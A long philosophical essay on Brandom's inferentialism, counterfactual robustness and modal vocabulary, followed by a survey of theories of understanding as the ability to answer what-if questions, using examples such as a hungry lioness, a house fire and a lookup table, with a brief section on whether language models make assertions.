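Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, also imagines an infallible tester for a made-up property, "gleeb", which lights up whenever, and only when, it is near something gleeb. Its owner would know which things were gleeb without knowing what she was saying about them when she called them that. Similarly, someone who had never heard of pneumonia could use a perfect classifier to sort X-rays without knowing that the label had anything to do with infection or treatment.

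### What a claim commits its speaker to

Most of the inferences that matter here are what Sellars called material inferences, not the kind that logic textbooks teach. For example, "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" lets us infer that Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh, and "Lightning is seen now" lets us infer that thunder will follow soon. These inferences are good because of what "west", "east", "lightning" and "thunder" mean, and Brandom holds that accepting them is part of having those concepts.

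Brandom argues that people can treat the step from lightning to thunder as a good one before they have the word "if". The word then lets them state the step openly, so that others can question it. A traditional logician would instead say that the inference has an unspoken premise, "If there is lightning, there will be thunder", which makes it logically valid. Brandom also shows how to define formally valid inference in terms of material inference. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is good and stays good whatever other words replace its non-logical ones. Material inference can't be defined in terms of formal validity in this way.

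Making a claim changes what a speaker has to answer for. Someone who says "That's scarlet" of a ball commits herself to the ball being red and coloured, even if she hasn't thought about either, and may not go on to call it green. Listeners can use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning, and they can ask for reasons. Brandom says that a speaker who has good reasons is entitled to the commitment. A forecaster who learns that a child has been pushing the barometer needle is still committed to her forecast but no longer entitled to it, until she withdraws it or finds another reason for it. Brandom sees conversation as largely people keeping track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which he calls scorekeeping.

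Sellars's story of a tie seller called John shows how a trained response and a commitment can separate in one person. As Brandom retells it, John has learned to tell green ties from blue ones by sight. Then his shop gets electric lighting, and ties that he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue in daylight. He still feels inclined to say "green", but he now holds back. What he could say is that he would call the tie green if he didn't know that this lighting misleads him. In time he learns to say "It looks green" instead. The tie produces the same response in him as before, but he no longer vouches for its colour. (The long version of his remark is already a counterfactual.)

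On this view, grasping a concept is a practical skill with two sides, a division Brandom takes from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. One has to be able to tell what entitles a person to apply the concept and what follows from applying it. The owner of the gleeb tester has only the first ability. Someone who knows that AWOL soldiers can be arrested, but not what makes a soldier AWOL, has only the second.

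Two sentences can be appropriate in the same circumstances but have different consequences. We could decide to use "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" in exactly the circumstances in which we would say "I will write a book about Hegel". But "If I will write the book, then I will write it" must be true, whereas "If I foresee that I will write it, then I will write it" could be false, because a bus might hit me first. A person who had learned only when to say each sentence could miss this difference.

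The skill comes in degrees. Brandom says a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does, because she has mastered more of the inferences that involve it.

### The hungry lioness

If all cats are mammals and Tom is a cat, then Tom is a mammal, whatever else we find out. Most everyday inferences are less secure. Philosophers call them defeasible, because adding a true premise can spoil them. For example, we expect a dry, well-made match to light when someone strikes it, but Brandom (2008), in *Modality and Normativity*, points out that it won't light in a strong magnetic field, that it will if a cage shields it from the field, and that even then it won't if there is too little oxygen. A doctor's inference from a symptom to a diagnosis is defeasible too, and nobody can list in advance everything that might undermine it. Adding "other things being equal" doesn't complete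 the list. If the phrase meant "unless something prevents it", the claim about the match would be empty, because it would hold whether or not the match lit.

Someone who uses a defeasible inference must therefore have some sense of what would spoil it. Brandom's example is the inference from "the lioness is hungry" to the conclusion that nearby prey animals she can see and reach are in danger of being eaten. The conclusion would still follow if she were standing two inches further east, if it were a Tuesday, or if a small tree ten miles away cast its shadow over a beetle. It would not follow if someone shot her with a tranquilliser dart, if the temperature suddenly dropped by 300 degrees, or if a plane crashed on her. Brandom calls the circumstances in which an inference would remain good its range of counterfactual robustness.

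Brandom thinks we could not make sense of someone understanding the sentence "The lioness is hungry" if they made no distinction at all between changes that would matter and changes that wouldn't. But they don't have to get any particular case right. A child might think that lionesses don't hunt on Tuesdays and still understand the sentence.

He supports this with an argument about changing one's mind. Most of our beliefs rest on defeasible inferences, and a speaker has to be able to justify at least a good number of them. Any new belief might undermine any of these inferences, and giving up a belief can too, as when we learn that there is no cage around the match. But nobody can recheck everything they believe whenever a beetle moves into the shade. People manage because they treat the beetle as irrelevant to the lioness and the dart as relevant. Someone who sorts new information this way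 is already distinguishing, in practice, between changes that would spoil an inference and changes that wouldn't.

This is a good argument that speakers need such an ability, but the ability may not amount to counterfactual knowledge. Part of it is knowledge of correlations. From a long enough weather log, someone could learn that a low barometer reading goes with a storm as often on Tuesdays as on other days, but less often on days when a child has been playing with the barometer.

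Another of Brandom's examples shows what such a log would leave out. Suppose that all the coins in a man's pocket are copper. If we learn that a certain coin came from his pocket, we should conclude that it is copper. But if he put a silver coin in his pocket, it would stay silver. A speaker who only had to revise beliefs in light of new information would need only the first piece of knowledge. The second concerns an intervention, so the argument from changing one's mind doesn't show that every speaker must know what interventions would do. The argument becomes more persuasive when the possible interference is new. Nobody has records of planes falling on hungry lionesses, but we know that the prey would be safe because we know what a lioness needs in order to hunt.

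### Does describing the world already involve knowing what would happen?

Brandom draws a conclusion about words such as "possible", "necessary" and "would", which philosophers call modal vocabulary. David Hume thought that we could understand perfectly well what happens, and then find that we had no idea what it meant to say that something had to happen. Brandom replies that nobody is in this position. He defends what he calls the modal Kant-Sellars thesis:

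- Anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already knows how to do everything needed to start using modal ones.
- The job of modal words is to state openly the connections between concepts that people already rely on when they use ordinary words.

For example, he says that people have grasped the concept "cat" only if they know that the cat could still have been on the mat if the light had been slightly different, but not if an asteroid had wiped out all life on earth.

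Brandom connects this ability to modal words by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described "if–then" statements as tickets that license inferences. Suppose someone believes that anyone who walks under a ladder will have some misfortune that same day. The natural way to deny this is to say that people *can* walk under ladders and be fine. So people who accept some inferences and reject others already have the ability they need to learn a use for "can". Brandom suggests that "q would be true if p were" means that p can't be true without q.

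O'Shea (2016), in *Concepts of Objects as Prescribing Laws*, traces the idea back through the American philosopher C. I. Lewis to Kant. When we walk around a house, we see its sides one after another, but we assume we could have seen them in a different order. When we watch a ship drift downstream, we assume its positions would have come in the same order wherever we had stood. Kant held that without some such idea of what we would have seen, we could not think of the house as existing independently of our looking at it. Lewis similarly argued that a mouse that disappears where there is no hole is not a real mouse, because part of what we mean by calling something a mouse is that it would not do that.

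Brandom's thesis about the people who write and read a record of correlations doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about what follows from the record itself. If he is right, anyone who understands the words "needle" and "storm" has some view about what would happen in other circumstances, though that view may be wrong. The inhabitants of the two towns with identical weather logs could all understand the word "barometer" and still disagree about what pushing the needle would do.

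### Which inferences count?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that theories of this kind make meaning unstable. If a word's meaning depends on the inferences people draw with it, we need to know which inferences count. Counting only those that hold by definition, such as the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried", requires a sharp line between definitions and other beliefs, and W. V. Quine had persuaded many philosophers, including both sides of this dispute, that there is none. If every inference counts, then two people who disagree about whether lionesses hunt at night mean different things by "lioness", and it is hard to see how they could be disagreeing. A child would also be unable to learn a first word without learning most of the others.

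Sellars held that only counterfactually robust inferences belong to a concept. Salis (2015), in *Counterfactually robust inferences, modally ruled out inferences, and semantic holism*, explains this with Brandom's examples. The inference from "this is copper" to "this melts at 1083.4°C" belongs to the concept copper, because any coin would melt at that temperature if it were made of copper. The inference from "this is in my pocket" to "this is copper" doesn't, because a nickel coin would still be nickel if it were in the same pocket. Scientists had to discover copper's melting point, so this view doesn't bring back the idea that meanings are definitions no evidence could overturn.

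Salis thinks nobody has shown directly that every robust inference belongs to a word's meaning. He defends the weaker claim that inferences that aren't robust do *not* belong to it. This would exclude a great many inferences, such as inferring that a shirt is red because it is in his wardrobe. He adds that people can grasp a concept after mastering only a few of the remaining inferences, and leave the rest to experts.

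This only partly solves the problem. Brandom says that every claim supports some counterfactuals, even the claim about the pocket, since a coin picked from it at random would be copper. Robustness is then a matter of degree, and someone still has to say how much is enough. A chemist and a child also disagree about which inferences about copper are robust. Salis can reply that the laws of nature fix the concept and that the two people grasp different amounts of it. But then some of what our words mean may be unknown to everyone who uses them. Brandom accepts this and says that we correct our concepts as well as our beliefs when we investigate the world. A critic who thinks that speakers must know what they mean will reject it.

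### Does the modal thesis fail?

In *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, Samuels and Scharp (2017) argue that the Kant-Sellars thesis about modality is false as Brandom states it. The thesis requires a single ability that is enough to let a person start using modal words and is also exactly what those words make explicit. Brandom proposes the ability to make counterfactually robust inferences. But to use the word "possible" a person must also be able to assert things, and Samuels and Scharp say that being able to infer doesn't supply this. If we add assertion to the ability, it may be enough for using modal words, but those words no longer make all of it explicit. A listener can't tell from the word "possible" whether the speaker is asserting something, since the word appears just as easily in a question or a supposition.

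The objection damages Brandom's larger project, which was meant to show that modal words can spell out the abilities they depend on. It does much less harm to the example of the lioness. Samuels and Scharp do not deny that modal notions are in some way implicit in ordinary description. They also suspect that their argument does not affect a parallel thesis of Brandom's, that anyone who can describe things already has the abilities needed to use words such as "ought" and "entitled". That thesis rests on the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and anyone who gives a reason is already asserting something.

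### What about animals?

The parrot is a convenient example because it only repeats a sound, whereas real animals do more. An ancient story attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus describes a dog that follows a scent to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds nothing and runs down the third without sniffing. If the dog really does this, it seems to treat the three possibilities as excluding one another, though it has no words for any of them. *Brandom and the brutes*, a paper in the journal Synthese, argues that Brandom has no good reason to restrict his theory to creatures with language, and that considerable evidence counts against the restriction.

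Brandom could answer that nobody can ask the dog for its reasons. That is true, but it shows that his account combines two things. One is sensitivity to what follows from what, and to what would undermine the inference. An animal might have this without language, and how much of it animals do have is a question for experiments. The other is responsibility to other speakers, which requires a community whose members can challenge one another. Language makes the second possible and greatly extends the first, since a person can consider a plane falling even if it never has. But if the dog has some of the first, its lack of language is no reason to group it with the thermostat.

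### Caring how things are

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that someone could have all of Brandom's inferential skill and still be missing something. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In the essay "Truth and Rule-Following", he later developed this remark into a theory of what it takes for thought to be about real things.

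One of Haugeland's main examples is chess. A player has to recognise a rook and see where it has moved, but she also has to insist that the rules hold. If the rook seems to have moved diagonally, she can't just accept this as a new fact about rooks. She looks again, asks whether someone knocked the board or cheated, and if nothing explains the move, she stops treating the game as chess. Scientists respond similarly when a measurement conflicts with a law they accept. They check the instrument and the calculation, and if the result persists, they may have to give up the law. In both cases people must be able to tell what is possible from what isn't, and must refuse to tolerate an apparent impossibility. Haugeland regarded this refusal as a deeper kind of commitment than Brandom's, because a person makes it to a whole way of understanding things and not only to other speakers.

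In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, which includes the calculation and pattern recognition that computers do extremely well, from judgment. To exercise judgment, a system has to know the difference between its picture of the world and the world itself, care about that difference, and defer to the world when the two conflict. Smith thought the computers of the time could reckon but not judge.

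The asthma rule shows what caring about the truth adds to inferential skill. Read as a causal claim, "asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia" implies that curing a patient's asthma would raise that patient's risk of dying of pneumonia. A skilled reasoner could correctly draw this conclusion and move on. The researchers on the pneumonia project instead looked for what had produced the rule, which required them both to know about asthma and to care that the rule was wrong.

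Caring is less clearly necessary for making a claim. A liar doesn't care whether his words are true, and a bored official may read out a statement without thinking about it, but both make claims, and other people rightly hold them to what they said. Brandom's theory handles such cases well because a commitment, in his sense, doesn't depend on what the speaker feels. Haugeland and Smith are more convincing about understanding, since an indifferent person is likely to leave mistakes uncorrected. Even there, "caring" needs a clearer test, because a thermostat also corrects a mismatch between its setting and the temperature of a room, and that isn't enough to show that it cares.

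### Do language models make claims?

Language models now pass the parrot's test easily. They treat "red" as excluding "green" and can say which changes would make the lioness harmless. Philosophers therefore argue mainly about whether the models take on commitments or only produce text that looks like reasons. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory suits the models because it explains meaning by inference and doesn't first require a mind with intentions. They find a source of norms in the training stage in which people rate a model's answers, though they admit tensions between the theory and the way models work. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, replies that this training, too, produces only statistical patterns, and that a model which offers reasons and retracts claims when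 prompted is simulating assertion. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, also argues that models don't make assertions, but for a different reason. On his view, asserting something roughly means intending to cause a belief in a listener, partly by having the listener recognise that intention. This requires an understanding of minds, which requires an understanding of causes, and he takes from Pearl the premise that standard models can't learn to understand causes from their data. Tiehen acknowledges that this premise is controversial, and experiments on what models learn bear directly on it.

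The dispute matters in practice because someone has to answer for what a chatbot says. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In that case, the company was an obvious party to hold responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies for someone else doesn't work in general, and that we must either deny that they speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. Brandom's account explains why this choice is difficult. A chatbot can withdraw a false statement when one user objects and then repeat it to the next. A person who did this would have to answer to both listeners and would lose the trust of anyone who found out. Until someone can hold a model to what it has said from one conversation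 to the next, it has at most part of what Brandom means by a commitment, however well it reasons about the lioness.

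## Is understanding the ability to say how things would have been different?

A speaker can have a good reason for a claim and still understand very little about it. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says the wiring was faulty. The boy believes him, and if a friend challenges the claim, he can answer that the fire chief told him so. He seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how a wire could start a fire, and Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

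Many philosophers think what the boy lacks is the ability to say how things would have gone if something had been different. Suppose a wire behind the living-room wall had come loose from its socket. A loose connection resists the flow of current, so it heats up when an appliance draws power through it. The family had left an electric heater running, and the hot connection charred the wooden frame of the wall until it caught fire. The circuit breaker, which cuts the power when a circuit draws too much current, never tripped because the heater was drawing no more than usual. Someone who knows how these facts fit together can say that turning off the heater would have prevented the fire and that a new breaker of the same kind would not have, while the boy can only guess.

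### Woodward's what-if questions

In the mid-twentieth century, the leading theory of explanation was Carl Hempel's, which held that we explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the facts of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a metal bar that rusts. The facts are the moisture in the air and what the bar is made of, and the law connects these with rust.

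A derivation can leave out what the event depended on. We can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. In the house example, loose connections also make lights flicker, so someone might predict the fire from the flickering. But fitting steadier bulbs would not have prevented the fire.

James Woodward, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, proposed that an explanation must answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It has to show how the outcome would change under interventions on the things it mentions. The fire chief's remark answers one such question, since it implies that with sound wiring there would have been no fire. A little physics answers many more. The heat that the connection gives off each second is

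H = I²R,

where I is the current and R is the resistance of the connection. With a current of 10 amps and a resistance of 0.5 ohms (invented figures), H is 50 watts, concentrated on a spot the size of a fingertip. At half the current it would be 12.5 watts. If an electrician had tightened the connection and brought its resistance down to 0.01 ohms, it would have been 1 watt.

Also in 2003, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock used this idea to argue that one explanation is deeper than another if the relationship it relies on would still hold under a wider range of changes. "The connection gives off 50 watts when the heater is on" is true of the house as it was, but it stops being true if someone tightens the wire or buys a smaller heater. The formula still holds after either change, so it gives a deeper explanation.

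They distinguish this from how many things a generalisation applies to. "Every heater of this model draws 10 amps" might be true in a million homes without showing what this heater would draw at a different voltage. The formula has limits too. A connection that overheats tends to corrode, which raises its resistance, so someone who treats R as fixed will underestimate how hot it gets after a few months. A deeper explanation would include how overheating changes the resistance.

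### Putting the answers into someone's head

A report in the fire chief's filing cabinet could contain all these answers without anyone understanding the fire. Woodward's theory describes what a good explanation has to provide, but understanding also requires a person to take the explanation in, which philosophers usually call grasping.

In *Understanding*, Grimm compares grasping with the mind to grasping with the hands. We can grasp a ball by taking hold of it, or a system of levers by moving one and seeing which others move. Grimm thinks that mental grasping is more like working the levers. Grasping how the fire depended on the wiring means being able to anticipate what would have happened with a tighter connection, a weaker heater or a brick wall.

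Grimm later described what such a person has in mind as a "mobile" map. It resembles the causal graphs used earlier for barometers and storms, with arrows from the connection and the heater to the heat, and from the heat and the wood to the fire. Someone who understands the fire can set the heater to half power on this map and follow the arrows to see what else changes, whereas a printed diagram of the accident keeps every value as it was that night.

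Alison Hills, who came to the subject from ethics, is more interested in reasoning. Someone might accept on good authority that eating meat is wrong because of how farm animals suffer, and then draw a blank when a friend asks about fish, or about animals that farmers treat well. Hills says that this person lacks "cognitive control". Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, sets out the six abilities that she thinks make it up. Applied to the house, they are the abilities to:

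- follow someone else's explanation of why it burned down
- explain this in one's own words
- infer from the faulty wiring that there would be a fire, or that there would probably be one
- draw the corresponding conclusion about a similar case, such as a loose connection in a barn
- work out from the fire that faulty wiring is the right explanation
- find the right explanation for a similar fire, such as one in the barn

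Hills adds the ability to give and follow explanations, which Woodward's questions don't test directly. But her list may be too easy to satisfy. An insurance clerk with good statistics could infer fires from faulty wiring and faulty wiring from fires, in houses and in barns, without knowing whether turning off a heater helps. Knowledge of correlations may be enough if we count only buildings as the clerk finds them as similar cases, but the clerk will need answers to Woodward's questions if we also count buildings that someone has altered.

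Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski place more weight on performance. They equate understanding with the ability to make correct what-if inferences, which other people can check. The person may use diagrams, equations or a computer simulation to make these inferences. A feeling of insight is a fallible sign of this ability, because people often think they understand everyday devices that they can't explain.

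The inferences have to be correct because someone can easily make wrong ones fluently. Grimm imagines a shaman in a coffee shop who believes he made a woman's cup spill by willing it, when her knee had bumped the table. He can readily say what would have happened if he hadn't willed it. People have always humoured him, so his belief fits his evidence. Grimm says the shaman has subjective understanding, meaning that the story is coherent to him, but lacks objective understanding, which also requires the story to be more or less right.

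In 2020, Finnur Dellsén extended the idea beyond explanation. On his account, people understand something to the extent that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. The model should also show where there is no dependence. So knowing that the fire melted a gas pipe, and that the storm that night had nothing to do with the fire, would add to someone's understanding of the fire, though neither fact helps to explain why it started.

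### Grasping a single statement

The boy might also fail to grasp the chief's statement. Xingming Hu holds in *Grasping a proposition* that people grasp a statement if and only if they process it in a way that lets them reason about relevant counterfactuals. For example, they should be able to say what else would change if the statement were true and some other fact were different, or what would give us good reason to doubt the statement. Being able to manipulate symbols is not enough, since a student can combine F = ma with F = GmM/r² to get a = GM/r², and put numbers into the result, with little idea of what the letters mean.

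A rival theory makes grasping a matter of conscious experience. Bourget says in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* that people who have never seen colours might believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. On this view, the boy might grasp that his house had burned down only when he saw the ruins.

Hu replies with a new version of a famous thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physics and biology of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Hu adds a child who lives in the same room and believes Mary when she says that ripe tomatoes are red. Mary can say whether a ripe tomato would look red if it lacked the pigment lycopene, or if someone shone a green light on it, but the child can't. Neither has ever seen red, but Mary seems to have the better grasp.

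Hu also argues that experience helps only if people can connect it with what they believe. When Mary leaves the room and sees a red tomato, the experience doesn't improve her grasp if she takes the tomato for a green one or gets its colour right by a lucky guess. She must be able to match colours and beliefs reliably, including in cases that haven't come up, and Hu says this is an ability to reason about counterfactuals.

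This seems right about why the house burned down, since the boy couldn't learn about the wire by watching the flames. It is less convincing about what it is like to lose a home. A neighbour might answer every question about the loss correctly and still feel, on seeing the ruins, that they had only now grasped it. If that is an improvement in understanding, the ability to answer what-if questions doesn't account for it.

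### Doesn't ordinary knowledge already bring these abilities?

Several philosophers think the boy's only trouble is that he doesn't know enough. They don't think a special kind of mental act separates understanding from knowledge.

Emily Sullivan argues that people who treat understanding as know-how confuse different senses of "ability". Knowledge requires abilities too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of her examples is that I know a traffic light is red only if I would also have got the colour right had it been different. In another, old 9-volt batteries in a cardboard box start a basement fire. Sullivan thinks anyone who knows that these batteries caused the fire should also be able to tell that AA batteries would not have.

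The traffic light example supports a weaker claim than Sullivan needs. If the light had been green, I would have believed that it was green, but this can be true of me even if I have never thought about it. A barometer meets the same standard, since its needle would have pointed elsewhere if the pressure had been different. Understanding the fire requires having the answers to what-if questions, not just responding to changes.

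Morita replies to the battery example by imagining that a fire marshal tells the homeowner's young daughter what caused the fire. She believes him because she can recognise a trustworthy source. She can do this without knowing what AA batteries would have done, or that tape over the terminals might have prevented the fire. In Morita's own example, Alice reads in a reliable textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly positive on one side and slightly negative on the other) because they are shaped like pyramids. She now knows this but may have no idea whether they would be polar if they were flat triangles with the nitrogen atom in the middle. (They wouldn't be, because the pulls of the three hydrogen atoms would cancel out.) Morita thinks that people use abilities to get knowledge, but that understanding something means gaining a new ability.

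In a 2019 paper, Hu defended knowledge in a way that is harder to answer. Suppose a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. We would naturally conclude that she doesn't know that her push moved the car. She should also be able to say that the car would still have moved if she had given her dog a different name. So knowing a cause seems to involve being able to answer some what-if questions.

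Morita accepts this but gives a different reason for it. The child can answer because she understands the word "because", and she had that understanding before she learned anything about this car. The boy whose house burned down can likewise say that sound wiring would have prevented the fire. The questions that matter are those that the meaning of "because" doesn't answer. Bob learns in a geology class that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the earth's rotation. He can work out that they would turn the other way if the earth did. But he may not be able to say whether the earth's rotation also decides which way water swirls down his bath. (It doesn't, because the effect is only pronounced on a very large scale.)

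Hu had already granted that knowing a cause is not enough for sophisticated understanding, so he and Morita disagree mainly about how to describe the lowest level. Morita also admits that it is hard to say which questions are deep enough to separate understanding from knowledge.

Paulina Sliwa and Kareem Khalifa can reply that Alice and Bob just need more knowledge. If Bob also knew that the effect depends on size, he could answer the question about the bath. Sliwa holds that understanding why something happened is knowing why it happened, and that people who seem to know without understanding lack some further knowledge. Khalifa grants that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial". Scientists get ordinary scientific knowledge by testing explanations against each other and learning to rule out bad ones.

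Grimm argues against treating this further knowledge as a longer list of facts. Suppose a calculator shows me that 207 + 86 = 293. I now know something that could not have been otherwise, but I don't *see* that it couldn't. It doesn't help if a mathematician assures me that the answer must be 293, because that only gives me one more sentence to accept. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise of an argument and every rule that Achilles adds, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. In the same way, someone could tell the boy that H = I²R, that heat chars wood and that charred wood catches fire more easily, and he could believe all of this without seeing how the facts connect.

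Grimm still thinks that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Like Aristotle, he takes it to be knowledge of causes, but he thinks this knowledge is a direct grasp of how one thing depends on another and not just acceptance of a true sentence about it. The dispute is then partly about how broadly to use the word "knowledge". Everyone agrees that the boy is missing something, and it is hard to describe what without mentioning questions he can't answer.

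Luck might separate understanding from knowledge more clearly. In one thought experiment, everyone at the scene of the fire except one honest officer has agreed to lie about the cause, and a neighbour happens to ask the honest one and gets a full account. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't *know* why the house burned down, since she could so easily have asked a liar. Pritchard and Hills think that she can still understand why. This fits the idea that understanding is an ability, because someone can know how to fix a computer even if they learned it by luck. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues instead that luck can ruin understanding just as it ruins knowledge. People's intuitions about such cases differ, so the cases don't settle much.

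### Is it enough to recognise a faulty wire?

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, agrees that understanding requires grasp, but he thinks people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. On this account, grasp isn't mainly about what would have been different. Dog owners have a good grasp of what a dog is because they can recognise one, even if they know nothing about genes. Grasp improves as people recognise instances more accurately and in greater variety.

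One of Strevens's examples is a physics student who learns that two forces act on a block on a slope, gravity and a push from the slope. After practice, the student draws both arrows correctly for blocks on slopes, but in other situations puts them in the wrong places or leaves them out. According to Strevens, the student doesn't yet grasp this kind of push. The boy's grasp of faulty wiring is even weaker, since he couldn't pick out a faulty connection from a row of good ones.

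Strevens insists that to grasp something, people must be able to recognise it without help. In the decades after the Second World War, physics laboratories hired people to look through huge numbers of photographs of particle tracks. Some became excellent at spotting protons but had little idea what a proton was. Strevens says their skill gave them hardly any grasp of protons because they depended on the physicists to produce the photographs.

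Strevens thinks you can grasp what you recognise without being able to use it. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number knows exactly what a prime is, even though they can do almost nothing with the idea except check whether a number like 41 is prime.

This is a plausible account of what it takes to know what an explanation refers to, but it doesn't replace what-if questions. An apprentice might reliably find loose connections by the brown marks around sockets, but think that loose connections do nothing worse than make lights flicker. She grasps one ingredient of the explanation but doesn't understand the fire. Strevens can agree, because he treats grasping the ingredients as a first step. He suggests that people grasp a causal structure by being able to recognise it too, and leaves the details to later work. But to recognise that the heat caused the fire, and didn't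 merely accompany it, the apprentice would need some idea of what would have happened without the heat.

### Could someone have all the answers and not understand?

Daniel Wilkenfeld describes an expert, Richard, who investigates the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Richard correctly suspects the rubber seals, called O-rings, and has a detailed model of how their failure would destroy the shuttle. Then a cover-up exposes him to a large amount of false evidence, and his confidence in this explanation falls to about 30%. Wilkenfeld thinks Richard still understands why the shuttle exploded. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon finds this odd, since Richard would give a different explanation or say he didn't understand the explosion.

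The what-if account helps explain Richard's case. He can say what would have happened with warmer seals *if* the O-rings were to blame. But if asked simply what would have happened on a warmer day, he would probably say that the shuttle would still have exploded. He understands a possible way for the shuttle to explode, which happens to be the real one, but he can't say with any confidence what would have happened to the real shuttle.

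A more serious problem comes from a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine that could pass for an intelligent person in a typed conversation just by looking up replies. Its programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might type. Block said such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster.

We can build a lookup table for the house too. Suppose that a fire starts if and only if the connection is loose, the heater is on, wood is touching the connection, and there is no device that would detect the heat and cut the power. Each of these four conditions either holds or doesn't, so the table has 2⁴ = 16 rows, and the fire starts in only one of them. Now add sixteen facts that make no difference, such as whether the front door is green. The table grows to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, and the fire starts in 65,536 of them. Someone who has never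 heard of electricity could use this table on her phone to answer every what-if question about these twenty factors correctly, but it is hard to believe that she understands the fire.

Wilkenfeld's later work suggests that the woman with the phone lacks compression. On his view, people understand something better when they can generate more accurate and useful information about it from a shorter description. A person who knows the rule can produce all 1,048,576 answers from one sentence, while she needs every row. Wei (2026) mentions this approach in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* and adds that a compact description must keep enough information to support an explanation.

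Compression alone probably isn't enough for understanding. Someone could replace the table with the line "F if A, B and C but not D" and use it without knowing what the letters stand for. The line is as short as the rule but gives no more insight than Hu's student had into F = ma. The correlation "flickering lights mean a fire is coming" is also compact and summarises a great deal of experience, but it doesn't help anyone prevent a fire.

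Another possibility is that it matters how people arrive at their answers. Suppose we learn that the plastic of the socket burns easily, so a fire can start even if no wood is touching the connection. Someone who knows the rule only has to drop one condition. The table now has 65,536 wrong rows, and someone who relies on it can't tell from the table which ones they are. The table is like Grimm's printed diagram, while the rule is part of a map that moves.

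A defender of the table could add a column for whether the plastic burns, and then one for whatever we learned next. If they kept adding columns forever, the table would answer every question correctly. We would then have to say either that the woman with the phone understands the fire or that understanding depends on more than giving the right answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's emphasis on performance pushes them towards the first option, unless they deny that looking up an answer is an inference. The second seems more believable to me.

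The table is less of a problem in practice, because with a hundred factors it would need about 10³⁰ rows, far more than anyone could store. Anyone who keeps answering new and varied questions correctly must therefore have something much more compact. The problem is more serious for small sets of familiar questions, whose answers are easy to memorise. Strevens invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30, and imagines someone who has only been told that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29. This person can identify every thrime without knowing what makes a number a thrime.

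### Could someone understand without the answers?

Suppose an arsonist was on his way to burn the house down that night, saw smoke and went home. The faulty wiring is still why the house burned, even though the arsonist would have burned it down if the wiring had been sound. Philosophers call the arsonist a backup cause.

Pearl and Mackenzie's firing squad raised a similar problem, which has a similar solution. We should also ask what would have happened if the wiring had been sound and the arsonist had still gone home. There would have been no fire. Hitchcock, Woodward and others identify the actual cause this way, by holding certain facts fixed.

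This method can give the wrong answer. Suppose that on another night the hot connection made the wood smoulder but also set off a heat detector, which turned on a sprinkler and saved the house. If we hold fixed that the wood was smouldering and imagine that the connection was sound, the detector would have stayed off and the house would have burned down. By this test, the faulty wiring saved the house, which is absurd. There are proposals for restricting which facts one may hold fixed, but no agreement on them.

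This is a problem for defining "the cause" in terms of counterfactuals, but less of a problem for the idea that understanding consists in knowing the answers to counterfactual questions. Someone who knows what would have happened with and without the loose connection, the smouldering wood, the detector and the arsonist, in every combination, seems to understand both nights, whatever we call the cause. But the single question "Would the house have burned down without the fault?" is a poor test of understanding when there may be a backup cause.

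Mathematics raises a different difficulty, because its truths couldn't have been otherwise. Dellsén describes another Alice, who has failed every subject at school but discovers a proof of Pythagoras's theorem on her own. She seems to understand why the theorem is true, but we can't ask her what would have happened if it had been false. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement that begins with an impossible "if" is automatically true, so "if 207 + 86 were 294, the house would not have burned down" and "if 207 + 86 were 294, the house would have burned down" are both true.

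Sometimes we can change something else instead. We can ask Alice what would happen if the angle between the two short sides weren't a right angle. The general formula is

c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos γ,

where γ is the angle between sides a and b. With sides of 3 and 4, a right angle gives a third side of exactly 5. An angle of 60° gives about 3.6, and one of 120° gives about 6.1. Someone who knows how the third side varies with the angle can see Pythagoras's theorem as the case where the last term disappears. Woodward himself allowed that some explanations answer what-if questions about changes that nobody could bring about, such as whether planets would have stable orbits if space had more dimensions.

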